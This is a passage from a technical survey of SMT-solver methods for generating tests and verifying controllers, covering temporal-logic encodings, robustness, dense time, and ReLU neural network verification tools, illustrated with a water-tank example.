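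To fix this, they add a second set of variables for "until" and "eventually" that covers another pass through the loop. At step k, these variables are true only if p holds there, so p can't be postponed again and must occur somewhere in the loop. Bersani and colleagues instead add one number for the step at which p occurs and require that step to be inside the loop.

Requirements can also refer to the past. For example, an engineer may want the controller to drain only if the level has been at 3 or more at some earlier point. The recursion then runs backwards, from step i to step i − 1. However, a state inside a loop has a different past on each round, so the formula's truth value there may take several rounds to stop changing. Biere and colleagues give a compact encoding that may return longer counterexamples than necessary, and another that guarantees the shortest ones but grows with the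 square of the formula's length.

Real numbers make loops harder to find, since a level may never return to exactly the same value. Bersani and colleagues give the example of a counter that starts at 0 and rises forever. The requirement that it eventually fall below 0 is false, but an encoding that requires a full loop finds no counterexample because the counter never repeats a value, so the requirement wrongly passes. Their own encoding requires only the true-or-false part of the state to repeat and tracks the numbers up to step k, so a tester can rely on the numbers in such a trace only up to that step. For a control system, it is usually simpler to write a deadline into the requirement, which removes the need for a loop.

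### Robustness as a constraint

The encoding so far only separates runs that meet the objective from runs that do not. A tester who also wants to know how close a run comes to a violation needs to include the robustness value in the query.

The robustness value of a formula is computed from the values of its parts. At step i, the statement x ≤ 4.5 has the value 4.5 − x(i). "Not" changes the sign of a value, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the steps it covers, and "eventually" takes the largest.

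A maximum is not a linear expression, so the solver needs another way to state it. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, introduce a new variable for each maximum. It must be at least as large as every argument, and it must equal one of them. For a minimum, the new variable must be no larger than any argument and again equal one of them. At depth 2, the robustness r of the tank's safety requirement is given by these conditions:

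r ≤ 4.5 − x(0), r ≤ 4.5 − x(1), r ≤ 4.5 − x(2), and
either r = 4.5 − x(0) or r = 4.5 − x(1) or r = 4.5 − x(2).

Without the second line, the solver could set r to −5 on a safe run and report a violation. The same kind of constraint can describe the ReLU in a neural network, max(0, z), because it is also a maximum.

Asking for r < 0 means asking for a violation, which the tank with the hand-written controller cannot produce, but the tester can ask for a near miss instead. With r ≤ 0.1, the solver can return the earlier test for a nearly full tank, which reaches 4.4. With r ≤ 0.01, it can return a test that starts at 2.99 and reaches 4.49. With r ≤ 0, the solver returns "unsat" at every depth, because the level can get arbitrarily close to 4.5 but never reaches it.

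Each minimum or maximum adds an "or" with one branch per argument, and nesting operators multiplies the number of branches. The plain encoding is therefore usually better for someone who only wants to find a violation.

### Solving the tank

For the safety requirement, the solver returns "unsat" at every depth a tester tries. These answers can't cover all depths, however many there are, but two small queries can. The first checks whether an initial level can exceed 4.5, which it cannot. The second drops the initial condition and checks whether a step from any level up to 4.5, even one that no real run reaches, can lead to a level above 4.5. From below 3, the next level stays under 4.5. From 3 upward, it is at most 4.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 4. The second query is therefore also unsatisfiable, and the level stays at or below 4.5 forever. A property proved this way is called an inductive invariant. The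 method generalises to k-induction, which assumes that the property has held for k steps in a row instead of one, and so can prove some properties that single-step induction cannot.

The second requirement is that a level of 3 or more fall below 3 within three steps. If a run may start at any level, the solver can return a spurious counterexample that starts at 10 and is still far above 3 three steps later. No real run reaches 10, so the engineer adds the invariant from the first proof. The solver then returns a run with the strongest inflow and levels 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3, which still violates the requirement because the last level is not below 3. But no real run reaches exactly 4.5 either, and the same argument as before shows that "below 4.5" is also inductive. With this slightly stronger invariant, the query is unsatisfiable and the requirement holds.

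Suppose someone typed 3.2 instead of 3 in the controller's guard. At depth 1 the solver still returns "unsat", since the initial level is at most 3. At depth 2 it can return x(0) = 2 with inflows of 0.1 and 0.5. The level goes from 2 to 3.1, where the faulty controller adds water again, and then to 4.6. This is a favorable case for the method because the test has only three numbers, the predicted trace shows where the controller went wrong, and the "unsat" at depth 1 shows that no shorter test exists.

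The induction query also fails for the faulty controller, and may return a single step from 3.1 to 4.6. The engineer cannot tell from that step alone whether a real run ever reaches 3.1. The bounded query shows this because it starts from a permitted initial level. Testers therefore need the bounded query even when they should try an induction proof first.

Biere and colleagues extended their encoding with a check that can detect when searching deeper will find nothing new, which turns a bounded search into a proof. The check slowed the encoding down, and they found that model checkers based on binary decision diagrams, an older way of representing sets of states, were still better for proofs. These drawbacks matter less for test generation, where a solver has to find runs rather than rule them out.

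### Why solvers cope well with written rules

At depth 20, the tank's query has 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of filling and draining, but the solver needs to check only a few of them. Suppose the SAT procedure assigns "fill" to the first four steps. The level starts at 0 or more and rises by at least 1 each step, so it is at least 3 after three steps, and the guard rules out a fourth fill. The solver then adds a constraint that these four choices cannot all hold, which removes 2¹⁶ combinations. Draining has a similar limit, because a level that starts below 4.5 and falls by at least 0.5 each step is below 3 after three steps.

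Conflicts like these also remain useful when the tester increases the depth, because the query at depth k + 1 repeats most of the query at depth k. Only the end of the run and the objective change, so an incremental solver keeps what it has learned from the rest. Biere and colleagues designed a version of their encoding to maximise what the solver can keep, and reported impressive speedups beyond those from the smaller formula. Because all copies of the transition relation are identical, a conflict that follows from the transition relation alone, without the initial condition, also holds at all other steps, and an encoder can copy it there.

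The arithmetic is also easy. Once the solver has chosen a branch at every step, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and fast, exact methods can solve them. These methods don't apply when the plant's equations multiply state variables or take their sines, however simple the controller is.

Depth remains a weak point even with written rules, as the long timers in Schrammel and colleagues' car alarm showed.

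### Measured speed

Bersani and colleagues added an SMT encoding to Zot, a tool for bounded checking, and compared it with the tool's earlier SAT encoding. On properties of service-based applications that both encodings could express, the SMT encoding was on average 55 times faster with the Z3 solver and 7.4 times faster with Yices, another SMT solver. On an older set of real-time specifications, Yices gave the larger average speedup, 21.4 times compared with 2.4 for Z3.

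These results are from 2010, are summarised informally, and are weak evidence about today's solvers. Part of the gain has a more lasting cause, which is that the SMT version represents time more compactly, even where the specification has no arithmetic. For example, it represents the loop with one integer, while the SAT version needs 2k + 3 true-or-false variables for paths of length k.

Zamponi and colleagues report recent solving times for formulas without a plant. Their tool, STLSAT, has three engines. The first is the SMT encoding described above, with a copy of every signal for each step up to the horizon. The second treats each signal as a function of time instead of copying it, and uses statements such as "for every time between a and b". The third, a tableau, builds a tree of the obligations that the formula creates and skips stretches of time in which nothing new can happen. The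 table gives solving times in seconds for five of their requirement sets, with a limit of 120 seconds.

| Requirement set | Requirements | Horizon | SMT copies | Functions of time | Tableau with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 4 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Irrigation | 3 | 160 | 0.03 | timeout | 0.04 |
| Aerospace | 31 | 1,010 | 37.6 | timeout | timeout |
| Powertrain | 9 | 1,250 | 1.07 | 0.02 | 25.0 |
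| CPS | 37 | 13,799 | timeout | 0.02 | timeout |

The SMT encoding handles short horizons easily but fails at a horizon of nearly 14,000 steps, as expected of an encoding that copies everything at every step. On randomly generated formulas, it was the slowest of the three engines on average. In one set of 2,000 random STL formulas, it was fastest on 14% of the satisfiable formulas that at least one engine solved and on 5% of the unsatisfiable ones. The tableau was fastest on 69% of the satisfiable formulas and 55% of the unsatisfiable ones.

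These results probably understate how well the SMT encoding performs in test generation. The tableau is fast because it skips idle stretches, but a plant has few of them because its state changes at nearly every step.

Zamponi and colleagues also found an error in STLTree, an earlier tableau tool that two of them had helped to write. STLTree could skip a moment when two obligations conflicted, and so accept a formula that no signal satisfies. A tester can easily catch this kind of error by evaluating the formula on the returned trace, but a wrong "unsat" is more dangerous because there is no trace to check.

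Smith and Leahy compared SMT with mixed-integer linear programming, the usual method for finding runs that satisfy an STL formula. A mixed-integer program consists of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it represents each "or" with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Smith and Leahy wanted to find moves for teams of robots that satisfy the formula, but a tester can use the same form of query to find inputs that satisfy its negation.

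Z3 was 50% to 96% faster than SCIP, an open-source mixed-integer solver, but slower than Gurobi, a commercial one. Of 720 problems, Z3 solved 679, Gurobi 695 and SCIP 471, and the rest timed out. Z3 did relatively better as the time horizon grew and relatively worse as the number of robots grew. Smith and Leahy attribute the effect of adding robots to their encoding, which follows each robot individually, while the mixed-integer version only counts the robots in each place.

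They also removed a connection that the first plan had used and asked each solver for a new plan. Z3 usually needed less than half its original time. This is encouraging for test generation, where a tester sends many similar queries in a row.

However, the plants in this comparison were graphs. A robot is either at a node or travelling to another, and the only quantities are travel times and numbers of robots. Smith and Leahy chose graphs because SMT needs a new encoding for each kind of dynamics, and they leave other kinds to future work. Their results therefore support using SMT for plants already reduced to a graph. For plants with real-valued levels or speeds, it is still unclear whether Z3 or a commercial mixed-integer solver is the better choice, so it would be sensible to try both.

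### Between the steps

Everything so far describes the tank only at whole steps. Suppose the inflow arrives early in each step and the controller drains late. From a level of 4.4, with an inflow of 0.5, the water rises to 4.9 before it falls to 3.9. The model contains only the levels 4.4 and 3.9. The proof that the level never exceeds 4.5 is correct for the model, but the real tank breaks the requirement.

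An engineer who knows where the peak occurs can fix this with little extra work by adding an intermediate level, x(i) + w(i), and applying the requirement to it as well. At depth 2 the solver then finds the violation, with x(0) = 2.9 and an inflow of 0.5 on both steps. In a continuous plant, such as a car or a pair of connected tanks, the worst moment can fall anywhere between two samples. A finer time step makes the model less likely to miss a peak, but each extra sample adds another copy.

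Dense-time methods treat time as a real number. In a well-behaved run of limited length, each part of an STL formula changes between true and false only a finite number of times. The encoding fixes a maximum number of changes and makes the time of each one an unknown for the solver to find. Between two consecutive changes, every part of the formula keeps the same truth value, so a finite number of variables can describe a continuous signal.

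Deadlines are the difficult part because "within 3 seconds" can start in the middle of one segment and end in the middle of another. Bae and Lee (2019) solved this with syntactic separation, which rewrites a formula into an equivalent one whose parts each depend on only one segment of the signal. Whether a violation exists can then be written as a first-order formula, which an SMT solver can always decide if the plant's motion follows polynomials. Bae and Lee call the algorithm refutationally complete for bounded signals, meaning that it finds a violation if one exists within the bounds. A result of "none" therefore guarantees that there is no violation within those bounds. Checking sampled signals can't guarantee this, because a violation could occur between samples.

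Later work from the same group made the encoding smaller and added the robustness value. POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic*, the project's summary page, explains that a yes-or-no check is not enough for physical systems because a small disturbance can make a system violate a requirement it had passed. The group's tool, STLmc, therefore verifies that the robustness value stays above a chosen threshold by making the formula stricter by that amount and running the ordinary check. With a threshold of 0.1, the tank's requirement changes from "at most 4.5" to "at most 4.4". The hand-written controller now fails, for example, when the level starts at 2.95 and the inflow is 0.5, because the level rises to 4.45.

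STLmc uses Yices for plants with linear or polynomial motion and dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, for plants described by ordinary differential equations. POSTECH's experiments with batteries, water tanks, cars and thermostats allowed up to 20 changes for linear models, 10 for polynomial models and 5 for differential equations. The differential-equation models generally took longest. On simpler requirements, that a system never enter a bad state, STLmc was comparable to established tools for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. For a car model with trigonometric motion, STLmc and dReach both finished within a minute, while Flow* timed out. dReach lists every possible sequence of switches, and their number grows quickly, so it ran out of time on some linear models, all of which STLmc solved.

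*STL model checking of continuous and hybrid systems* instead computes the set of all states the system could be in during each short time interval, and checks the formula on this sequence of sets. This reduces the continuous-time problem to a discrete-time one. This method is less direct for testing, because a set that overlaps the forbidden region does not show which input leads there, whereas an SMT solver returns one run with its times and values.

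Dense time lets a tester choose exactly when a disturbance arrives, but the run has to be short. If a controller samples its sensors ten times a second and may switch modes at every sample, a limit of 20 changes covers at most two seconds of operation.

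## Encoding one evaluation of a neural network

An encoder translates a trained network into constraints that a solver can work on. It gives each unit one variable for its input and one for its output. The weights are fixed after training, so each unit's input is a linear expression in the outputs of the previous layer. Only the activation functions, which map a unit's input to its output, are not linear.

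### ReLUs as constraints

A ReLU is a maximum, so it has the same kind of encoding as the robustness value. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, write a = max(0, z) as

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and (a = 0 or a = z).

For the tank's learned controller, the solver receives:

- z₁ = x − 2 and z₂ = x − 3
- a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ z₁, and (a₁ = 0 or a₁ = z₁)
- a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ z₂, and (a₂ = 0 or a₂ = z₂)
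- u = 1 − a₁ + 2a₂

The two "or"s give four phase patterns, of which three are possible.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Levels | Output u |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ 2 | 1 |
| active | inactive | 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 | 3 − x |
| active | active | x ≥ 3 | x − 3 |
| inactive | active | none | none |

Zavatteri and colleagues give a complete query for a network of the same size, y = 2 − ReLU(2x + 8) + 5·ReLU(−3x − 7). The requirement is that an input of 0 or less always gives an output of 0 or less. The encoder adds the negation of this requirement, x ≤ 0 and y > 0. One solution is x = −3, where both ReLUs output 2 and y is 10.

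A mixed-integer solver needs the same choice in a different form. Suppose z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number h. With a variable d that can only be 0 or 1, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ h·d, and a ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

If d is 1, the last constraint forces a = z, and if d is 0, the third forces a = 0. For a tank level between 0 and 4.5, z₁ lies between −2 and 2.5, so the last two constraints become a₁ ≤ 2.5·d₁ and a₁ ≤ z₁ + 2·(1 − d₁).

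The solver starts by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear but less exact. At a level of 2, the first ReLU should output 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to about 1.1. If the only known bounds on z₁ were −100 and 100, the constraints would allow anything up to 50. Tight bounds on each unit's input therefore save the solver a lot of work.

### Policies that pick an action

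Many learned policies compute a score for each action, and the controller takes the highest-scoring one. Suppose the tank's network had three outputs, y₁ for filling, y₂ for holding and y₃ for draining. The controller would drain when y₃ ≥ y₁ and y₃ ≥ y₂. In the transition relation, each action becomes a branch with its own next level, much like a guard in the hand-written controller. If the highest scores tie, these inequalities allow more than one action, so the encoder has to make some of them strict to match the program's tie-breaking rule.

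To find a state in which the controller wrongly drains, the solver must satisfy both inequalities, but to find one in which it fails to drain, it only has to make at least one of them false, which adds an "or" to the formula.

Zavatteri and colleagues used such constraints for a household robot. Its network has 28 inputs, such as the distance to the nearest child, and rates how appropriate each of eight tasks would be. If a child is within 0.6 metres, mopping the floor must have the lowest rating, so a violation is any state where one of the other seven ratings is lower. When the solver found violations, the researchers added corrected examples to the training data and trained a new network. They repeated this until the solver found none.

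Their checking times also depended heavily on the weights. For networks with ten hidden layers of ten units, checking took about 2 seconds per round at one learning rate and about 140 seconds at another.

Such queries are often applied to navigation policies. Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 agents to reach a target without hitting obstacles and selected the five best (*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but verification found inputs that lead each of them to an unsafe action. In a separate measurement, the same agents had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. Random trials can easily miss failures this rare. However, a query about one evaluation may return a state that the robot can never reach.

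### Splitting on every ReLU

A general SMT solver can take the ReLU constraints as they stand, with each unit's phase as one more choice for its SAT procedure.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes ACAS Xu, a classic test case of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, phase patterns. Most of these are impossible, like the fourth pattern for the tank, but the solver has to rule them out.

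The SAT procedure is poorly suited to doing so because it treats "a₁ = 0" as a true-or-false variable and has no information about the layers. It may fix phases near the output first and detect only much later that no input produces them. It also spends time on units whose phase does not affect the answer.

### Reluplex

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, delays these choices. It first ignores the "or" in every ReLU and uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to look for values that satisfy the remaining constraints. It then adjusts any values that violate a ReLU, and splits that ReLU into its two cases only if these repairs keep failing.

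Suppose a tester wants a level between 0 and 4.5 at which the tank's network adds at least 1.2. One possible run goes like this:

1. Simplex returns x = 0, a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.1, which gives u = 1.2. The first ReLU is right, but the second should output 0 because its input is −3.
2. Lowering a₂ to 0 would make u too small again, so Reluplex changes the ReLU's input instead. It sets z₂ to 0.1, which moves the level to 3.1.
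3. At this level, a₁ must be at least 1.1, which reduces u. Simplex makes up for this by raising a₂ to 0.65, and the second ReLU is wrong again.
4. Further repairs move the level to 3.65, 3.925 and 4.0625. The values approach 4.2, where everything would fit, but never reach it.
5. After a set number of repairs, Reluplex splits on the second ReLU. If it is inactive, u is at most 1, so there is no solution. If it is active, the level is at least 3, so the first ReLU must be active too. Then u = x − 3, and simplex returns x = 4.2.

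The run needs one split instead of two. In a large network the reduction can be much greater, because the solver can satisfy many ReLU constraints without splitting.

Bound tightening can avoid even this split. Since u = 1 − a₁ + 2a₂ must be at least 1.2 and a₁ cannot be negative, a₂ must be at least 0.1. The second ReLU is then active and the level is at least 3.1, so the first ReLU is active too. With both phases known, the problem is linear.

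### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how much of the original procedure has since changed.

DeepSoI is now the default method for repairing ReLUs. It adds up how far each ReLU is from being correct and tries to reduce that total to zero, instead of repairing one pair of values at a time. If it has to split, it picks the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently beats Reluplex in practice.

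Splits have also become faster. Marabou introduces a variable for the difference a − z, which can never be negative. To make a ReLU active, it sets the upper limit of this difference to 0, and to make it inactive, it sets the upper limit of a to 0. Neither change adds an equation, so simplex does not have to rebuild its table of equations. This cut the running time of the simplex component by more than half.

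The third change is a component that uses the network's layers to calculate bounds. The simplest method, interval propagation, passes a range of values through one layer at a time. For tank levels between 2.5 and 3.5, the first ReLU outputs between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second between 0 and 0.5. From these ranges alone, u could be between −0.5 and 1.5. Its true range is only 0 to 0.5. The calculated range is wider because interval propagation ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same level.

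Linear bound propagation keeps that information by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. The first ReLU is active throughout this range, so a₁ = x − 2. For the second, a₂ ≥ z₂/2 holds at every level, because a ReLU never outputs less than half its input. Together they give

u ≥ 1 − (x − 2) + (x − 3) = 0.

This calculation proves without any split that the network never drains the tank between these levels. The proof depends on the slope, since a slope of 0 or 1 instead of ½ gives only u ≥ −0.5.

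By default, Marabou runs a linear method of this kind at each new point in its search. Every split narrows the ranges, which may fix the phases of more units. For networks with at most ten inputs, Marabou can also divide the range of an input and give the parts to different processors. Most controllers that read a few physical quantities, like the tank's, have few enough inputs for this.

### Why conflicts exclude less

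With the hand-written controller, conflicts between a few branches let the solver skip most of the search. But in a fully connected network, every unit can affect every unit in the next layer, and through that layer every output, so a conflict about the output may involve the phases of nearly all units. If it involves 290 of 300 phases, the solver can rule out only 2¹⁰ of the 2³⁰⁰ phase patterns, and the next conflict may rule out almost as few.

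It is also hard to work backwards from a network's output to its input. If the hand-written controller fills the tank, the level must be below 3, but an output of 0.5 from the learned controller could mean a level of 2.5 or 3.5. In a deep network, the inputs that lead to one output may be scattered over many separate regions. The solver has to work backwards because a test objective usually restricts the end of a run.

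Conflict learning can still be useful for networks. NeuralSAT combines it with bounds on the network's values and is competitive with other verifiers. However, Wu and colleagues describe full conflict learning in Marabou as work in progress.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Older controllers in particular often use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or the similar tanh. These curves are not made of straight pieces, so no finite number of case splits makes them linear.

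Interval constraint propagation handles constraints by narrowing the ranges of their variables. *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues) explains the method with h = x + y, where h lies between 1 and 9, x between 1 and 3, and y between 4 and 10. The sum is at least 5, so h must lie between 5 and 9. Since h is at most 9 and x is at least 1, y is at most 8. The solver repeats such steps for every constraint, and when they stop helping, it splits a range in two and examines each half.

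A solver can easily bound a single sigmoid's output from its input z, or its input from its output. If z is between −1 and 2, the output is between about 0.27 and 0.88, and if the output must be at least 0.5, z must be at least 0. Sums are harder. Suppose the outputs of two such units must add up to between 1 and 1.2. The first output could then be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.93, which is wider than its original range, so the constraint doesn't narrow it. A network adds up many units in every layer, and Scheibler and colleagues found it very hard to deduce inputs from outputs.

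The solver iSAT3 normally breaks every formula into small steps, with a variable for each intermediate result. In a check of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, the query for a single time step created 46,907 internal true-or-false variables and took 2.07 seconds. With added built-in functions that compute bounds for the whole network and the cart directly, the same query needed 145 variables and took 0.34 seconds.

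Narrowing ranges may never produce an exact answer. For example, the constraints y = x and y = x + 0.001, with both variables between 0 and 1, contradict each other, but each round of narrowing removes only a thousandth of the range. iSAT3 therefore ignores steps that make too little progress and stops dividing ranges below a minimum width. It may then return a small box of values as a "candidate solution". Each constraint has a solution somewhere in the box, but there may be no point that satisfies all of them.

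dReal, the nonlinear solver that STLmc uses, gives its uncertain answer a precise meaning. The user chooses a small number δ, and dReal answers either "unsat" or "δ-sat". "Unsat" means that the original formula has no solution. "δ-sat" means that a solution exists if every constraint may be off by up to δ. If all variables have limited ranges, an algorithm can always give one of these two answers, even for formulas with exponentials and sines.

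A "δ-sat" answer may come with a near miss instead of a violation, so the tester has to run the returned test before reporting a fault. For example, no run of the hand-written controller reaches a level of 4.5, but a query for one may make dReal, with δ = 0.01, return "δ-sat" and a run that peaks at 4.495.

Marabou instead replaces each sigmoid with straight-line bounds. If the solution it finds does not lie on the true curve, it adds tighter lines around that point and solves again.

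### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method for verifying all such networks would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

One of the competition's benchmarks shows the connection by turning SAT problems into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The condition "p or q or not r" can become the unit ReLU(r − p − q), which outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. To exclude inputs such as 0.5, the second output adds up ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) for every variable p, which is 0 only when p is exactly 0 or 1. An input therefore solves the SAT problem if the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0.

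Conversely, if the right phase for every ReLU is given, the remaining problem is linear and can be checked quickly, so the full problem is in NP. Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Finding every failing region, rather than a single failing input, is harder still. Corsi and colleagues describe it as #P-hard, the counting counterpart of NP-hard.

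For sigmoid and tanh, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always give the exact answer. Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved in 2023 that this question is equivalent to Tarski's open problem about arithmetic with the exponential function. This is one reason solvers return weaker answers such as "δ-sat".

These results concern the worst case. Marzari and colleagues note that exact methods can take exponentially longer as a network grows, but a particular network may be easy if bounds fix most of its phases. The competition also has a benchmark for networks where bounds leave many phases undecided. A tool called Relusplitter makes a property harder to verify by rewriting the network so that it computes the same function but has more units that could be in either phase.

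### What current tools solve

The annual VNN-COMP is the main comparison of verification tools. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven in 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find a counterexample. The table shows results for five of the 13 tools on the 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track.

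| Tool | Approach | Solved | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bound propagation with splitting | 3,164 (94%) | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | several bounding methods with splitting | 3,108 (92%) | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | bounds on sets of values, with splitting | 2,679 (79%) | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds | 2,637 (78%) | 998 | 1,639 |
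| SuperSimple | gradient search, then bounds without splitting | 1,551 (46%) | 1,007 | 544 |

Bound propagation is clearly ahead. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the kind of calculation that proved u ≥ 0 for the tank. It adjusts the slopes automatically and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT, the highest-placed tool built like an SMT solver, came fourth. It gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Marabou, which came second in 2023, did not take part. Two developers spent two months directing an AI coding assistant that wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck.

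The two approaches overlap, since both NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN calculate bounds and split on ReLUs. They differ mainly in how much they rely on search.

A tester will care most about counterexamples, and SuperSimple, the simplest tool, found 85% as many as the winner and slightly more than NeuralSAT. It looks for violations by following the network's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input brings the output closer to a violation. It fell behind mainly on proofs. For a single evaluation, it therefore makes sense to try a gradient search first and use a solver when that fails. The tester still has to run any counterexample found, because VNN-COMP's organisers reported that some counterexamples in 2025 worked on one machine and not on another.

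The share of solved problems varies with the network and the property. The table gives results for six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Aircraft part lifetime | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% | 100% |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 84% | 84% |
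| Image generator and checker | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 95% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% | 69% |

The original checks on ACAS Xu took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor guide for test generation, because properties of image networks usually cover only tiny changes around one picture. In one benchmark with up to 7.4 million parameters, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Test generation searches a much larger region, often every state the controller might meet. The safety-certificate benchmark is the closest to test generation, because its properties cover the whole state space and its networks include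 the system's dynamics. Those networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

### The gap to robot policies

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA, an openly released model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, 50 times as many as the competition's largest network and more than 500,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Its input includes an image, so a tester also needs a way to describe which images are realistic. No exact solver is close to handling such a policy over all the situations a robot may face.

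Policies that only control movement can be much smaller. The default network in legged_gym, a popular package for training walking robots, has three hidden layers with 512, 256 and 128 units, which comes to a few hundred thousand parameters at most. Verifiers handle networks of this size, though mostly for small input regions. The package's default activation function, ELU, contains an exponential, so a solver designed for ReLUs cannot encode it exactly. Training the policy with ReLUs from the start avoids this problem.

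## Repeating the network at every time step

With a learned controller, the unrolled formula contains one copy of the network for each step. All copies have the same weights, but each reads a different level and so has its own variables. The plant's equation connects each copy to the next.

### The tank with the learned controller

To look for a violation of G (x ≤ 4.5) at depth k, the solver receives the same initial condition, inflow limits and objective as with the hand-written controller. Only the rule for the next level changes. For each step i from 0 to k − 1, it is now

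a₁(i) = ReLU(x(i) − 2), a₂(i) = ReLU(x(i) − 3),
u(i) = 1 − a₁(i) + 2a₂(i), and x(i+1) = x(i) + u(i) + w(i).

Each ReLU here stands for the constraints from the previous section, including their "or".

At depth 1 the solver returns "unsat" because the level cannot exceed 3.5 from any starting point. It also returns "unsat" at depth 2, but only narrowly, because the level can reach exactly 4.5. At depth 3 the solver can return x(0) = 2 with inflows of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

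| Step | Level | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Output u | Inflow | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 6.0 |

The tank ends 1.5 above its limit, so the robustness value is −1.5. On the same test, the hand-written controller drains the tank at steps 1 and 2, and the levels are 2, 3.5, 3 and 2.

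The two ReLUs have four phase patterns per step, so there are 4³ = 64 combinations at depth 3, compared with 2³ = 8 for the hand-written controller. One of the four patterns can never occur, which leaves 3³ = 27 combinations, and the plant rules out most of those. The network always fills the tank to 3 or more from a level between 2 and 3, and a level above 3 never falls back. Let L stand for a level below 2, M for one between 2 and 3, and H for one above 3. Apart from runs that touch exactly 2 or 3, the first three levels can only be LLM, LLH, LMH, LHH or MHH, and only LHH and MHH can lead to a violation at step 3.

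For MHH the levels are

x(1) = 3 + w(0),
x(2) = 3 + 2w(0) + w(1),
x(3) = 3 + 4w(0) + 2w(1) + w(2).

The starting level no longer appears, and the first inflow counts four times as much as the last. A single inflow of 0.4 at the first step is therefore enough to violate the requirement, giving levels of 3.4, 3.8 and 4.6. A single inflow of 0.01 also leads to a violation, but the doubling takes nine steps to carry the level past 4.5. If the real inflow is always this small, a tester who stops at depth 3 will miss the fault, but a query at depth 9 has 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations of phases.

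### Bounds that widen with depth

A solver can fix many phases in advance if it has good bounds on the level at each step. Interval propagation calculates bounds quickly. If the level is between 0 and 3, for example, it bounds u between 0 and 1, so the next level is between 0 and 4.5. That range then becomes the input to the second copy of the network, and its errors grow.

| Steps taken | True range of levels | Range from interval propagation |
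|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3.5 | 0 to 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 to 4.5 | −1.5 to 9 |
| 3 | 3 to 6.5 | −7.5 to 22.5 |

After two steps the true level is at least 2, so the first ReLU in the third copy must be active. The calculated range still allows both phases, so the solver may have to split on them even though the inactive phase is impossible. A later copy of the same network can therefore be harder for the solver than an earlier one.

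Linear bounds are tighter, but they also lose precision over many steps. Marzari and colleagues write that a 2021 method, which carries approximate sets of states around the loop, gives more conservative results as the time horizon grows. Splitting the sets to restore precision takes more computation.

### Three steps of a cart and pole

Scheibler and colleagues ran into these difficulties in 2015, when they unrolled their cart-and-pole controller over several steps. Their network reads the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and outputs a force. One control step lasts 20 milliseconds.

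The solver iSAT3 does not accept the differential equations that describe the cart and pole. The team instead translated the simulator used in training, which approximates the motion with ten small steps inside every control step. Writing out those ten steps gave a formula with more than 400 constraints, so the plant can account for a large part of an unrolled formula.

The experiment used two properties and a time limit of 900 seconds. The simple property is about which states the system can reach from a given range, so the solver mostly calculates forwards. The complex one is about whether the system can reach a particular set of states, so the solver must make many deductions from outputs back to inputs. The table gives times in seconds for the plain encoding and for the version with built-in functions.

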